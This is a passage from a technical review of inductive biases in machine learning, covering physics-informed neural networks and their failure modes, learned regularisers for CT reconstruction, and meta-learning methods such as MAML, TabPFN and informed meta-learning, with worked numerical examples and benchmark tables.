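The ISTA example shows that this works. Once the second entry is zero, one step with threshold t changes the first entry from x to 0.2x + 0.8 − t. The fixed point is therefore x* = 1 − 1.25t, which is 0.9 for t = 0.08. The formula gives the derivative −1/(1 − 0.2) = −1.25 without going through the thirteen steps ISTA took to get close to x*.

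Shlezinger and colleagues place these models in the same family as unrolled networks, but note that unrolled networks give up convergence in exchange for a short, fixed running time. With an equilibrium model, the user can decide after training how precisely to solve for x*, but the designer must make sure that a fixed point exists and that repeatedly applying f reaches it. The usual way is to restrict f so that it always brings two different inputs closer together, as the factor 0.2 does in the example. This restriction also limits what f can express, but a less restricted layer may never settle.

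## Regularisation: penalties during training and learned regularisers at inference

A fixed layer requires a known calculation, but much scientific knowledge consists of equations that a correct answer must satisfy, without the steps for finding that answer. Training penalties and learned regularisers can both use such equations because they only need a score for how badly a candidate answer violates the equation.

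### An equation in the loss

The best-known training penalty belongs to *physics-informed neural networks*, which Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis (2017) introduced in *Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part I)*; the journal version followed in 2019. These networks describe quantities such as temperature or flow speed, which vary with time t and position x. (Here x is a position, not an image.) Suppose that such a quantity u obeys an equation u_t + N[u] = 0, where u_t is its rate of change over time and N[u] stands for the remaining terms. The network takes t and x as inputs and returns an estimate u_θ(t, x). Its loss is

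L(θ) = (1/N_u) Σᵢ |u_θ(tᵢ, xᵢ) − uᵢ|² + λ · (1/N_f) Σⱼ |f_θ(tⱼ, xⱼ)|², with f_θ = ∂u_θ/∂t + N[u_θ].

The data term, on the left, compares the network's output with N_u known values, usually the state at the start and at the edges of the region. The equation term contains the residual f_θ, the amount by which the network's output violates the law. Its N_f points, the *collocation points*, can lie anywhere, because computing f_θ doesn't require the true u. Deep learning software can compute the derivatives in f_θ automatically.

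The main example was Burgers' equation, u_t + u·u_x − (0.01/π)·u_xx = 0, a simplified model of fluid flow whose solution develops a very steep front. Raissi and colleagues trained a network with 3,021 parameters on 100 known values and 10,000 collocation points. The network reached a relative error of 0.067% after about a minute on one graphics card.

The method is attractive because switching to a new law takes little work. A researcher rewrites the few lines of code that define f_θ and leaves the network unchanged, whereas a hybrid would need a new design. The law must be differentiable, but the researcher does not need to know how to solve it. Its coefficients can also be trainable, so the same set-up can estimate an unknown viscosity from measurements. However, each trained network represents one solution, so a new starting state requires retraining.

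The error for Burgers' equation varied sharply with the number of known values and collocation points. With 100 known values and 7,000 collocation points it was 0.068%, but it rose to 27% with only 4,000 collocation points, and to 120% with 7,000 collocation points but only 20 known values. Raissi and colleagues acknowledged that training was not guaranteed to find the best solution.

### What the weight does

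The convection equation, u_t + βu_x = 0, shows what λ controls. It describes a pattern moving sideways at speed β without changing shape. If the pattern starts as sin x and the region wraps around at its edges, the solution is sin(x − βt). With exact data, this solution makes both terms of the loss zero whatever the value of λ, so λ doesn't change the ideal answer, but it does change how wrong answers compare.

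When β = 50, two useless solutions can each have a low loss, depending on λ. A network that returns zero everywhere satisfies the equation exactly, and its data term is ½, the average of sin²x. A network that returns sin x at all times, as if the wave stood still, matches the starting state exactly, and its equation term is λβ²/2 = 1,250λ. The zero solution therefore has by far the lower loss when λ = 1, but the frozen wave has the lower loss when λ is below 0.0004.

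Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, found that training does end in such places. They used a four-layer network with 50 neurons per layer and averaged at least ten runs per setting. The method worked for small β, but the relative error was 75% at β = 20, 90% at 30 and 96% at 40. Adding diffusion and a chemical reaction gave errors between 51% and 96%, depending on the strength of the diffusion. Changing the weight λ altered the error but did not eliminate it. Lowering λ made the loss smoother and easier to minimise, but the resulting solutions violated the equation.

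They then showed that the network was large enough to represent the solutions and that the errors came from the training. They first trained it on a small β and raised β in steps, starting each time from the previous weights, which they called curriculum regularisation. The errors at β = 20, 30 and 40 dropped to 1.0%, 2.0% and 5.3%. For the problems with diffusion, they had the network predict one short stretch of time after another, starting each from the end of the last, and kept the total number of collocation points the same. This brought the errors down to between 1.2% and 2.8%.

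### Why the training fails

Krishnapriyan and colleagues thought the equation term made the loss so rugged that the optimiser got stuck at a high value. In later experiments, however, failed networks often had a loss close to zero. Two explanations have followed.

In *FP64 is All You Need*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) attribute failures of physics-informed networks to rounding. Deep learning normally uses 32-bit numbers, which can't represent relative changes smaller than about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. A common implementation of L-BFGS, the usual optimiser for these networks, stops when its progress falls below 10⁻⁷. With 32-bit numbers, rounding can trigger this stop long before the network reaches the solution. Xu and colleagues took a network that had failed in this way, switched to 64-bit numbers and continued training. The loss fell only a little further but the error fell steeply, so no barrier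 in the loss separated the wrong answer from the right one. The table shows the average errors of plain physics-informed networks on four standard test equations, relative to the size of the solution.

| Equation | 32-bit numbers | 64-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Convection (β = 50) | 69.0% | 0.59% |
| Reaction | 97.9% | 2.7% |
| Wave | 27.5% | 0.80% |
| Allen–Cahn (sharp moving boundaries) | 97.2% | 1.6% |

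Except on the reaction equation, the plain network with 64-bit numbers also had lower errors than every specialised architecture in the comparison.

Andersen and Matsubara (2026), in *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, argue that precision is only part of the answer. The loss checks the equation at the collocation points and nowhere else. For the convection equation it is easy to write down a function that exploits this:

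u(x, t) = sin(x − βt) · g(t), where g(t) = cos²(πt/2h) up to time h and zero afterwards.

Inserting this function into the equation gives the residual sin(x − βt) · g′(t). The slope g′ is zero at t = 0 and for all t ≥ h, so if the collocation points lie on a grid with time step h, the residual is zero at every one of them. The function also matches the starting state, so the loss is exactly zero. But its wave has vanished after the first time step, while the true wave never does. With h = 0.01, the residual reaches 157 between the first two rows of points, and its mean square over the whole region is about 62.

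Andersen and Matsubara saw this pattern in real networks, where the residual dipped at the collocation points and rose between them. In failed runs, the loss at a large set of random points outside the training grid stayed high while the training loss fell. More precision didn't always help. On the wave equation, a 64-bit network that succeeded with 10,201 points failed with 144. An ordinary penalty on the size of the weights was enough to remove the failures, even with 32-bit numbers.

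A better remedy also penalises the slope of the residual at each collocation point. In the example above, the residual is zero at t = 0 but changes there at a rate of up to π²/2h², about 49,000, so this penalty would rule out the false solution. Combined with 64-bit numbers, the penalty gave errors more than ten times smaller than those of the best earlier methods on all four equations, using up to 23 times fewer points.

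The two explanations are compatible. Andersen and Matsubara found that, on the Allen–Cahn equation, training and test loss both stayed high with 32-bit numbers, which indicates a poor optimiser rather than overfitting. Higher precision solved the problem. Precision helps training reach a low loss, while a dense grid or a slope penalty makes it more likely that a low loss means a correct solution.

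Other work from 2026 changes the optimiser. Derivatives in the loss make it very steep in some directions and almost flat in others, and ordinary gradient descent makes little progress along the flat ones. Second-order methods use the curvature to rescale each step. They need a lot of computation, but these networks typically have only tens of thousands of parameters. In *An Optimisation Framework for the Well-Conditioned Training of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026), a representative run brought the loss below 10⁻²⁹ in 331 steps, though given the example above, one would still want to see the residual at points outside the training grid. *Global Convergence of Second-Order Methods for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) gives convergence theory for such methods, covering linear equations and very wide networks.

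The 2021 failures are therefore no longer evidence that training penalties cannot work. They do show that a penalty acts only where it is evaluated, which here means only at certain points in space. It also has no effect after training, when it is no longer evaluated.

### A score for each new image

A learned regulariser avoids the limit in time, because the score remains in use after training. Let x be an image again. In more general notation, the earlier CT formula reads

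x̂ = the x that minimises D(Hx, y) + αR(x).

D is the misfit, usually ½‖Hx − y‖², and α replaces λ. The scanner model H appears only in D, so a user with a different scanner can replace H and keep the regulariser R.

Habring and Holler interpret the formula probabilistically throughout their review. If p(x) is the probability density of images before any measurement, then R(x) = −log p(x), with a suitable α, makes x̂ the most probable image given the readings. For example, an image might be a single pixel whose value has mean zero and variance 0.04, measured directly with noise of variance 0.01. Then R(x) = x²/(2 · 0.04) = 12.5x² and α = 0.01, so the solver minimises ½(x − y)² + 0.125x², which gives x̂ = y/1.25 = 0.8y. More accurate readings would make α smaller and move x̂ towards y.

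For real images, nobody knows the distribution p. Ratti (2023), in *Learned reconstruction methods for inverse problems*, points out that this separates learned methods from the usual Bayesian ones, where the prior is chosen to express a belief. In learned reconstruction, the distribution of images is a fact about the world that we can learn about only from a sample.

Many regularisers have the form

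R(x) = Σⱼ Σ_pixels ψⱼ(Wⱼx),

where each Wⱼ is a small filter that responds to a local pattern and the curve ψⱼ determines how much a response of a given size costs. If the filters take differences between neighbouring pixels and ψ(r) = |r|, this is *total variation*, the classical hand-made preference for smooth regions. A learned version trains the filters and the curves. A larger one replaces the whole expression with a deep network that returns a single number.

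### What convexity guarantees and costs

R is convex if its value halfway between two images never exceeds the average of its values at the two. The misfit D is convex when H is a matrix, so the sum is convex too. Every local minimum is then a global one, and the solver doesn't need a good starting point to find it. Convexity also limits the effect of noise. For two sets of readings y₁ and y₂, the reconstructions satisfy ‖Hx̂₁ − Hx̂₂‖ ≤ ‖y₁ − y₂‖. This bound doesn't limit changes in the null space of H, the part of the image that the scanner doesn't measure.

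However, convexity limits how R can rank images. If two images show the same sharp edge one pixel apart, their average has a blurred edge. If R gives the two sharp images equal scores, it can't give the blurred one a worse score, even though a radiologist would consider it worse.

One compromise is to let the curvature of D offset some non-convexity in R. In denoising, where H is the identity, ½(x − y)² has second derivative 1, so the second derivative of αR can be as low as −1 and the sum stays convex. Regularisers whose downward curvature is bounded in this way are called weakly convex. This approach works only partly for CT with few views, because D is flat along the null space of H.

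### Four ways to train R

*Bilevel learning* trains R on pairs of true images and readings. It looks for the parameters θ that minimise the error of the reconstructed image x̂(θ), which is itself the solution of a minimisation problem. In the one-pixel example, if αR is θx²/2, then x̂ = y/(1 + θ). The average error is smallest at θ = 0.25, the same value that the known distribution gives.

Training requires the derivative of x̂ with respect to θ. The condition that x̂ is a minimum supplies it without retracing the solver's steps, much as in the deep equilibrium models described earlier:

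dx̂/dθ = −S⁻¹J.

S contains the second derivatives of the objective with respect to x, and J contains the mixed derivatives with respect to x and θ. For the single pixel, S = 1 + θ and J = x̂, so the derivative of x̂ with respect to θ is −y/(1 + θ)². For large images, applying S⁻¹ requires a separate iterative solver. Differentiating only the last step of the original solver takes less computation. In the example, this gives −τx̂, where τ is the step size, which has the right sign but a somewhat different magnitude.

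In 2018 bilevel learning was practical only for regularisers with few parameters. Lunz, Öktem and Schönlieb (2018), in *Adversarial Regularizers in Inverse Problems*, therefore proposed *adversarial regularisation*, which trains R to tell good images from bad ones. The good images are true ones, and the bad ones are crude reconstructions H†y, such as the output of filtered back-projection. The two sets needn't show the same patients. The loss is

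mean of R(x) − mean of R(H†y) + μ · mean of max(‖∇R‖ − 1, 0)².

The last term keeps the slope of R at or below about 1. Without it, training could lower the loss indefinitely by scaling R up. Lunz and colleagues proved that if projecting the crude reconstructions onto the set of true images recovers the distribution of true images, the distance to that set is an optimal R. The slope limit also determines α. The slopes of the two parts of the objective should cancel at a true image, so α should equal the average size of Hᵀ·noise (or twice that, if D lacks the factor ½).

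Adversarial training learns a critic that separates true values from noisy ones, rather than learning −log p. For the single pixel, with true values of variance 0.04 and noisy ones of variance 0.05, the best critic is R(x) = |x|. Used as a regulariser with α = 0.08, it moves every reading towards zero by 0.08, whereas the exact prior shrinks every reading by a fifth. In the original tests on photographs, adversarial regularisation reached 28.2 dB, compared with 26.3 dB for total variation and 28.8 dB for a network trained on matched pairs.

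*Score matching* aims for −log p directly. The obvious method, choosing θ to make the training images as probable as possible, fails because probabilities must add up to one over all conceivable images, and nobody can compute that total for a large network. The gradient of log p doesn't contain it. So one adds noise n of variance σ² to clean images and trains R to predict the noise, by minimising

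the mean of ‖σ²∇R(x + n) − n‖².

By Tweedie's formula, the best R is −log of the density of the *noisy* images, so it is slightly biased. In the one-pixel example with σ = 0.1, R becomes 10x² instead of the correct 12.5x². Less noise reduces the bias but makes R imprecise for images unlike the training set. Score matching needs only clean images and does not involve H.

*Plug-and-play* methods never write R down. The proximal step in solvers such as ISTA amounts to removing noise, so one can use a trained denoising network Q in its place:

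x_new = Q( x − γHᵀ(Hx − y) ).

A denoiser Q, trained once, can then serve many problems. However, there may be no regulariser R for which Q is the proximal step, and then the iteration doesn't minimise anything. Learned proximal networks guarantee that R exists by building the denoiser as the gradient of a convex function. Also, a denoiser trained on squared error returns the average of the plausible images, not the most probable one. Proximal matching corrects this with a loss that rewards only very close matches.

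Wolf, Fadili and colleagues (2026), in *Physics Matters in PnP*, argue that the denoiser can't be used without regard to H. Its input is the true image plus an error that contains γHᵀ·noise, and in CT the matrix Hᵀ smears noise along the rays. A denoiser trained on independent noise in every pixel hasn't been trained on such errors. Their recovery bounds support replacing Hᵀ with a matrix B that turns the scanner's noise into the kind the denoiser learned to remove. The bounds concern an ideal denoiser and its approximation by a network, so they don't establish how much a mismatch degrades the reconstruction in practice.

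### The 2025 comparison

Hertrich, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Regularization Functionals for Inverse Problems*, rebuilt the main methods in one code base and tested them on the same data. They first added noise with standard deviation 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, to greyscale photographs. They used 400 photographs for training and validation and 68 for testing. The table gives the PSNR in decibels and includes only the best of three bilevel variants.

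| Regulariser | Parameters | Bilevel | Adversarial | Score matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex filters and curves | 15,000 | 28.01 | 27.96 | 27.94 |
| Convex network | 26,000 | 27.90 | 27.77 | 27.73 |
| Weakly convex filters and curves | 15,000 | 28.60 | 28.48 | 28.48 |
| Difference of two convex networks | 53,000 | 28.58 | 28.20 | 27.93 |
| Plain convolutional network | 200,000 | 28.89 | 28.34 | 27.59 |
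| Total deep variation | 400,000 | 29.24 | 28.62 | 27.96 |
| Least-squares residual | 4 million | 29.27 | – | 27.61 |

Total deep variation passes the image through several U-Net-like blocks before scoring it. The least-squares residual is ½‖x − U(x)‖², where U is a network that restores images, so an image that U leaves unchanged has a score of zero. For comparison, total variation reached 27.30, and DRUNet, a denoising network with 32.6 million parameters that was trained on much more data, reached 29.41.

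The training scheme has little effect on the convex models. The filters and curves in the first row vary by 0.07 dB, while the least-squares residual loses 1.66 dB when trained with score matching instead of bilevel learning. Relaxing convexity slightly gained about 0.6 dB with the same 15,000 parameters. The three methods for computing the bilevel gradient differed by at most 0.08 dB. The third, MAID, adjusts the solver's accuracy during training. It brought the convex filters close to their best result in about 200 seconds, almost twice as fast as the others, but it suits only small models.

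For CT, Hertrich and colleagues simulated scans of 362 × 362-pixel images from 60 angles and tested two kinds of regulariser on 128 images. They trained the first kind on the photographs and fitted only two numbers on five CT images, the weight α and a factor s that rescales the image's brightness before R is applied. They trained the second kind on 3,522 CT images, with H available during training.

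| Regulariser | Photographs: bilevel | Photographs: adversarial | Photographs: score matching | CT: bilevel | CT: adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex filters and curves | 32.17 | 32.14 | 32.12 | 32.30 | 32.23 |
| Convex network | 31.99 | 31.94 | 31.85 | 32.16 | 31.98 |
| Weakly convex filters and curves | 32.65 | 32.61 | 32.32 | 32.85 | 32.48 |
| Difference of two convex networks | 32.45 | 31.98 | 31.76 | 32.56 | 31.93 |
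| Plain convolutional network | 32.69 | 32.04 | 30.03 | – | 32.29 |
| Total deep variation | 33.23 | 32.43 | 32.32 | 33.67 | 32.33 |
| Least-squares residual | 33.11 | – | 30.26 | 33.72 | – |

Filtered back-projection alone gave 19.98 dB and total variation 30.99. A U-Net with 34.5 million parameters, trained to clean up filtered back-projection output, gave 33.03. A version of learned primal-dual, the unrolled network from the previous section, gave 33.71 with about one million parameters. When trained on CT data, the best learned regularisers therefore match the unrolled network and beat the U-Net, and total deep variation does so with 400,000 parameters.

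The results from training on photographs are more surprising. Total deep variation used only five medical images, to fit α and s, yet it scored 33.23, higher than the U-Net trained on thousands of scans. Its gain over total variation was 2.24 dB, about four fifths of the 2.73 dB gained by the best CT-trained model. This is good evidence for training regularisers without H. The readings and H already determine much of the image, so R only has to determine the rest, using features that photographs and scans share, such as edges, smooth regions and noise. The training pairs are also easy to make by adding noise to photographs. For three models, adversarial training with CT images and H scored slightly lower than the same scheme on photographs.

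CT-specific training changed both the images and the role of H, so it is unclear which change accounts for the remaining 0.1 to 0.6 dB. The tests used an exact scanner model and Gaussian noise, which is simpler than the noise in a real scanner. None of the regularisers trained on photographs gave images as sharp as the U-Net's or the unrolled network's.

The only plug-and-play method in the study, a learned proximal network with four million parameters, transferred poorly from photographs to CT. It reached 28.33 dB on photographs. On CT it reached 31.29 dB, barely above total variation, and training on CT images raised this to 32.08 dB. This is consistent with the warning by Wolf and colleagues about denoisers that ignore H, but a single model is weak evidence.

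Hertrich and colleagues also tested two regularisers that learn which small image patches are probable. A mixture of Gaussians scored 27.46 on photographs, 31.94 on CT after training on photographs, and 32.55 on CT after training on CT. An invertible network with three million parameters scored 27.74, 32.17 and 32.63 in the same three tests. Both were weak at denoising, although the Gaussian mixture reached 28.46 with its original solver. Their strength is that they need few training images, because each image contains thousands of patches.

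The training scheme matters most for large non-convex models. On CT, the least-squares residual trained on photographs scored 33.11 dB with bilevel learning and 30.26 dB with score matching. The latter is worse than total variation and has nearly double the mean squared error of bilevel learning. For the convex filters, the same change lowered the score by only 0.05 dB. This is probably because a small convex model can represent only a limited range of functions, so any sensible training method gives nearly the same R. A large network can fit the training images in many ways, and score matching trains it only on images with a little noise. The solver may start far from such images, where R is untrained. Bilevel learning runs the solver during training and corrects R when the resulting image is bad.

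A related scheme, network Tikhonov, shows the same problem. It trains a network to return the artefacts in a crude reconstruction and zero for a clean image, then penalises the network's output. A version of the least-squares residual used with this scheme scored 27.09 on photographs, 30.64 after transfer to CT and 32.01 after CT training. The scheme's training and validation losses kept improving while the reconstructions often got worse.

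Bilevel learning takes more computing time. Training the least-squares residual on one graphics card took 41.2 hours with the full derivative, 13.3 hours with the shortcut through the last solver step, and 9.2 hours with score matching. Small models took less than an hour with the shortcut. The schemes can also be used in sequence, as Hertrich and colleagues did when they started their bilevel runs from the result of score matching. They recommend the shortcut as the default wherever matched pairs and computing power are available.

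Optimising each photograph took less than a second with most regularisers, one to two seconds with the larger ones and 77 seconds with the Gaussian mixture. However, the user can inspect the objective and adjust α. Hertrich and colleagues consider learned regularisers less likely to invent structure than networks that produce the image directly. Even so, in a photograph of a castle, two large models, total deep variation and the least-squares residual, produced a convincing window whose shape differed clearly from the real one.

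## Meta-learning: acquiring the prior from many related tasks

Learned regularisers beat total variation because a network trained on images captures more about what images look like than anyone has managed to write down. Advocates of meta-learning extend this reasoning from images to learning in general. Experts usually supply a learner's bias by hand, which Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, sees as limited by how much they know and how much of that they can transfer to the machine. A handwriting expert, for example, knows to straighten tilted characters, which makes every letter easier to recognise. Baxter thinks many other, undiscovered biases would also help with all letters. A learner trained on enough letters could find them by itself.

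### Baxter's model of bias learning

Ordinary learning theory takes the hypothesis set, also called the hypothesis space H, as given. In Baxter's model the learner chooses H as well, from a family of candidate spaces. It does so in an *environment* of related tasks, described by a probability distribution Q over tasks. The quality of a space is

er_Q(H) = the average, over tasks P drawn from Q, of the smallest error on P that any function in H achieves.

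A hypothesis space scores well if it contains a good solution to a typical task, and the solution can be a different function for each task. The learner doesn't know the task distribution Q, so it samples n tasks with m examples of each. It then picks the space with the lowest average error on these samples, using the best function in the space for each task.

Suppose that in every task the output is y = θ(x₁ + 2x₂), and only θ changes between tasks. Each candidate space H_r contains the functions θ(x₁ + r·x₂) for one value of r. Two examples from one task are enough to solve for both θ and r. Once r is known, a new task needs only one example. If x₁ = x₂ = 1 and y = 6, then θ = 2.

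With only one example per task, however, almost any r fits every task perfectly because θ can compensate, so the learner could not identify r = 2 from any number of tasks. With many examples of a single task, the learner would find r = 2 but would have no evidence about whether other tasks share it. Baxter's main theorem therefore requires both n and m to be large enough.

For neural networks that share a set of features across tasks, Baxter shows that the number of examples needed per task grows as

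a + b/n,

where a is the number needed if the right features are already known, and b measures how many different feature sets the learner has to consider. Take a = 50 and b = 10,000 and ignore the constants. A single task then needs 10,050 examples, each of 100 tasks needs 150, and each of 10,000 tasks needs 51. The cost of finding the bias is shared among the tasks, but the cost of learning each task never disappears.

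The guarantee is an average over tasks from the same environment, so it allows large errors on a few tasks. If the average error is 5%, at most one task in ten can have an error of 50% or more. The guarantee does not cover tasks from a different environment. An expert no longer has to choose the space itself, but still has to choose the family of spaces and decide which tasks count as related.

### MAML and its learned starting point

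Baxter's theorems do not specify how to search for a good bias in practice. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) introduced *model-agnostic meta-learning* (MAML) in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*. MAML stores the bias in a network's starting weights, which *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020) describes as the model's inductive bias, a set of assumptions about what the tasks have in common.

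MAML has two nested updates. The inner update adapts the shared start θ to task i with a gradient step on a few examples:

θᵢ′ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ).

The outer update then measures the loss of the adapted weights on new examples of the same task, adds up these losses over a batch of tasks, and changes the start to reduce the sum:

θ ← θ − β∇_θ Σᵢ Lᵢ(θᵢ′).

The start doesn't have to perform well on any task. It only has to perform well after the inner step.

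In a simple example, θ is a single number, and a task with target c has the loss ½(θ − c)². There are two training tasks, with c = 1 and c = 3, and the inner step size α is 0.5. The gradient of the loss is θ − c, so one inner step moves θ halfway to the target. From θ = 0, the adapted values are 0.5 and 1.5. The outer gradient is 0.5 · (0.5 − 1) + 0.5 · (1.5 − 3) = −1, so with β = 0.5 the initial θ moves to 0.5. The next outer update moves it to 0.875, and it converges to 2. From there, one inner step gives 1.5 for the task with c = 1 and 2.5 for the task with c = 3.

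For a new task with c = 50, one step reaches only 26. Starting from 0 would have reached 25, so what MAML learned from the two training tasks barely helps here. More steps would still approach the target, since each one halves the distance, but getting within 0.2 takes eight steps, compared with three for c = 3.

Ordinary training on both tasks at once would also end at 2. The methods differ when some tasks are easier to adapt to than others. If the second loss is instead (θ − 3)², which is twice as steep, an inner step of 0.5 lands exactly on 3 from any start. The best starting point for MAML then depends only on the first task, so it is θ = 1, and one step solves both tasks. Ordinary training minimises the sum of the losses before adaptation, which gives 2.33. One step on the first task from there reaches only 1.67, short of the optimum at 1.

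The factor 0.5 in the outer gradient comes from differentiating through the inner step, which requires second derivatives of the loss and, for a large network, an extra backward pass. Finn and colleagues also tried leaving out the second derivatives, which in the example means replacing 0.5 by 1. They tested both versions on photographs from five classes new to the network, with one labelled photograph per class. Full MAML classified 48.7% of new photographs correctly and the simplified version 48.1%. Fine-tuning an ordinary pretrained network gave 28.9%, though stronger plain baselines have since narrowed the gap.

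MAML's sine-wave experiment shows more clearly what kind of prior it learns. Each task was a wave with its own height and shift. After meta-training, the network could fit a new wave from five points. Even when all five lay in one half of the range, it continued the wave correctly into the other half, so the periodic shape was already in the starting weights. A network pretrained on all the waves together failed, because different waves require contradictory outputs for the same input.

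### Prior-data fitted networks

MAML runs gradient descent on every new task. A *prior-data fitted network* (PFN) instead takes the labelled examples and the new cases together as input and returns its predictions in a single pass, without changing its weights. To train it, the designers choose a prior and use a program to draw millions of artificial datasets from it. Some of the labels in each dataset are hidden, and the network learns to predict them from the rest of the data.

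This procedure approximates Bayesian prediction. *TabClustPFN* (2026), which extends the method to clustering, gives the target as

p(y | x, D) = ∫ π(y | x) p(π | D) dπ.

Here π is a process that could have generated the dataset D. The integral averages the predictions of all such processes, weighting each by the probability of its process given D. It is usually impossible to compute, but a network can learn its value from examples.

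Suppose the prior contains two kinds of coin, equally common, which land heads 80% and 20% of the time. The program draws a coin, flips it three times and hides the last result. Among all the datasets that begin with two heads, the third flip is also heads in a share of

(0.8³ + 0.2³)/(0.8² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.76.

This is exactly the Bayesian answer, and a network that learns to predict the hidden flip arrives at it without ever applying Bayes' rule. (It has to look at the first two flips because the coin varies. If one rule solved every training task, the network could ignore the new data.)

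The coin example also shows what happens when the prior is wrong. A fair coin might land heads 52 times in 100 flips. Neither coin in the prior is fair, but these results are 256 times more likely with the 80% coin than with the other, so the network predicts heads on the next flip with probability 0.80. With MAML, a task outside the family was slow to learn, but here the network is confidently wrong after 100 flips, and more data will not correct it.

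PFNs are therefore a partial exception to the claim that people can't write down useful priors. Their designers write the prior as a program that generates datasets rather than a formula that scores functions. The program can contain many processes that nobody could invert by hand, and the network learns the inversion.

### TabPFN and tree ensembles

The best-known PFN works on tables, where each row is a case, such as a patient, and the task is to predict one column from the others. For about twenty years the strongest methods for tables were gradient-boosted decision trees, such as CatBoost, XGBoost and LightGBM. These add up the predictions of many small trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. Deep learning struggled with tables because most are small and the same number can mean different things in two columns.

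*Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) trains TabPFN on about 100 million synthetic tables. To make each table, a program draws a random causal graph, sends random noise through it, and transforms the values along each connection with small neural networks, decision trees or rounding into categories. It then picks some nodes of the graph as the input columns and another as the column to predict. It also adds defects found in real tables, such as missing values, so that the network learns to handle them. Training took two weeks on eight consumer graphics cards.

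Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on real datasets with up to 10,000 rows, scaling the scores so that the best method on each dataset got 1 and the worst got 0. With default settings, TabPFN averaged 0.939 over 29 classification datasets, while CatBoost averaged 0.752 with default settings and 0.822 after tuning. In 2.8 seconds, TabPFN outperformed an ensemble of the strongest other methods tuned for four hours. The gap was smaller on regression datasets, at 0.923 against 0.875 for tuned CatBoost.

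TabPFN's range has since grown from datasets of 10,000 rows to datasets of a million. In *TabPFN-3*, the Prior Labs Team (2026) compared the May 2026 version with rivals on TabArena, a public benchmark of 51 datasets. In a single pass, TabPFN-3 beat tuned ensembles of CatBoost, LightGBM and XGBoost in about 80% of comparisons. It beat AutoGluon, a combination of many models tuned for four hours, in 56%. A slower variant that spends more computation on each prediction raised these figures to 93% and 69%.

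Much of the work on TabPFN-3 went into the prior. The previous version did badly on rapidly oscillating functions, so the team improved the oscillating functions in its data generator. They also added tables with spatial structure or changes over time, and tasks in which the test rows differ from the training rows. When a PFN lacks some knowledge, its designers can add it by simulating the missing cases, which is often much easier than redesigning a network.

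Competitors have taken the same approach. 凤凰网's *稳准智能联合清华发布Limix-2* (2026), a Chinese news report, said that LimiX-2 ranked first on TabArena in September 2026. The model has 400 million parameters and an upgraded synthetic data generator. SAP (2026), which now owns Prior Labs, made TabPFN-3.5 available in the same month, and NVIDIA (2026) published the rival Kumo Tabular. In November, Amazon's Mitra-v2 took the lead among single models on TabArena. *Mitra-v2* (Kong, 2026) attributes this to a broader mix of synthetic data.

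Comparisons in particular fields also mostly favour tabular foundation models. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), TabPFN-3 beat CatBoost on 13 of 14 datasets about loan defaults and 6 of 7 about the size of the losses. In *Tabular Foundation Models in Financial Predictions*, Huang (2026) found Google's TabFM more accurate than several tree models at predicting changes in company earnings, although some of the trees were faster. In *TabBioMed*, Ioannidis (2026) found these models the most accurate overall across 94 biomedical datasets, but trees and tuned conventional networks remained competitive and often did better when computing time was limited.

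Hospital records are the clearest exception. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 led XGBoost on small datasets about diabetes (0.842 to 0.828), heart disease and breast cancer, but XGBoost led on two collections of intensive-care records (0.819 to 0.792 and 0.792 to 0.759). The title of another study, *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*, suggests a similar result. So as of late 2026, a prior learned from synthetic tables is the better default, but a tuned tree ensemble is still worth trying on any important dataset.

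### Conditioning on knowledge in ordinary language

After meta-training, the only way to give MAML or a PFN more information about a particular task is through more examples. *Towards Automated Knowledge Integration from Human-Interpretable Representations* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) addresses this with *informed meta-learning*. Each training task comes with a piece of knowledge K, such as the sentence "this function is increasing", and the model learns to predict the hidden labels from both K and the examples D. In effect, it learns to translate K into a prior over functions, p(f | K), which an engineer would otherwise have to do by hand for each new piece of knowledge.

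The model has one network that turns the examples into a list of numbers and another that does the same for K. It adds the two lists, uses the sum to define a distribution over possible functions, and makes its predictions from that distribution. During training, K is sometimes left blank, so the model also works without it.

One experiment involved predicting a day's temperatures from at most ten early readings, with a two-sentence weather forecast as the prior knowledge K. The forecast improved the model's log-likelihood, a score that rewards giving high probability to what happened, by 17% with one reading but only 1% with ten. These results somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because the language model GPT-4 wrote the forecasts from the day's true temperatures, and real forecasts are less reliable.

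A second experiment used photographs of bird species that were absent from training. The model had to tell five species apart from one labelled photograph of each. It got 82.2% right from the photographs alone and 89.1% when it also had descriptions based on human-written captions. Descriptions alone gave 87.4%, but this fell to 50.3% when GPT-4 rewrote the captions as one description per species. Accuracy therefore depends heavily on how the knowledge is expressed.

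Kobalczyk and van der Schaar prove that true knowledge can't make the ideal prediction worse on average. But a trained network only approximates the ideal, and with too few training tasks it can do worse than a model that isn't given the knowledge. It also follows the knowledge only approximately. When given a day's minimum and maximum temperature, it sometimes predicted curves that went beyond them, which a purpose-built model could rule out. The method also needs many earlier tasks that come with both data and descriptions. To diagnose rare diseases, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest learning from common ones, whose symptoms are well described in textbooks.

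### Starting weights against architecture

If starting weights can hold a prior, the architecture may not have to. Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* by meta-training 430 models of four types: plain fully connected networks, convolutional networks, transformers, and LSTMs (which read their input as a sequence and keep a memory of it). They used an extension of MAML that also learns the size and direction of the inner step.

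The easiest of their three problems was learning a rule about objects, such as "red and square", from a few labelled cases. Given five cases as images, networks with random initial weights scored between 63.5% and 71.7%, depending on the architecture. After meta-training, all four architectures scored between 82.3% and 85.8%, and with more cases the differences nearly vanished.

The second problem used handwritten characters from many alphabets. The networks saw five examples of each of 20 unfamiliar characters and then had to tell the characters apart. Random guessing would be right 5% of the time.

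| Architecture | Random start, 200 steps | Meta-learned start, 1 step | Meta-learned from ancient alphabets only, 1 step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 28.5% | 75.3% | 60.1% |
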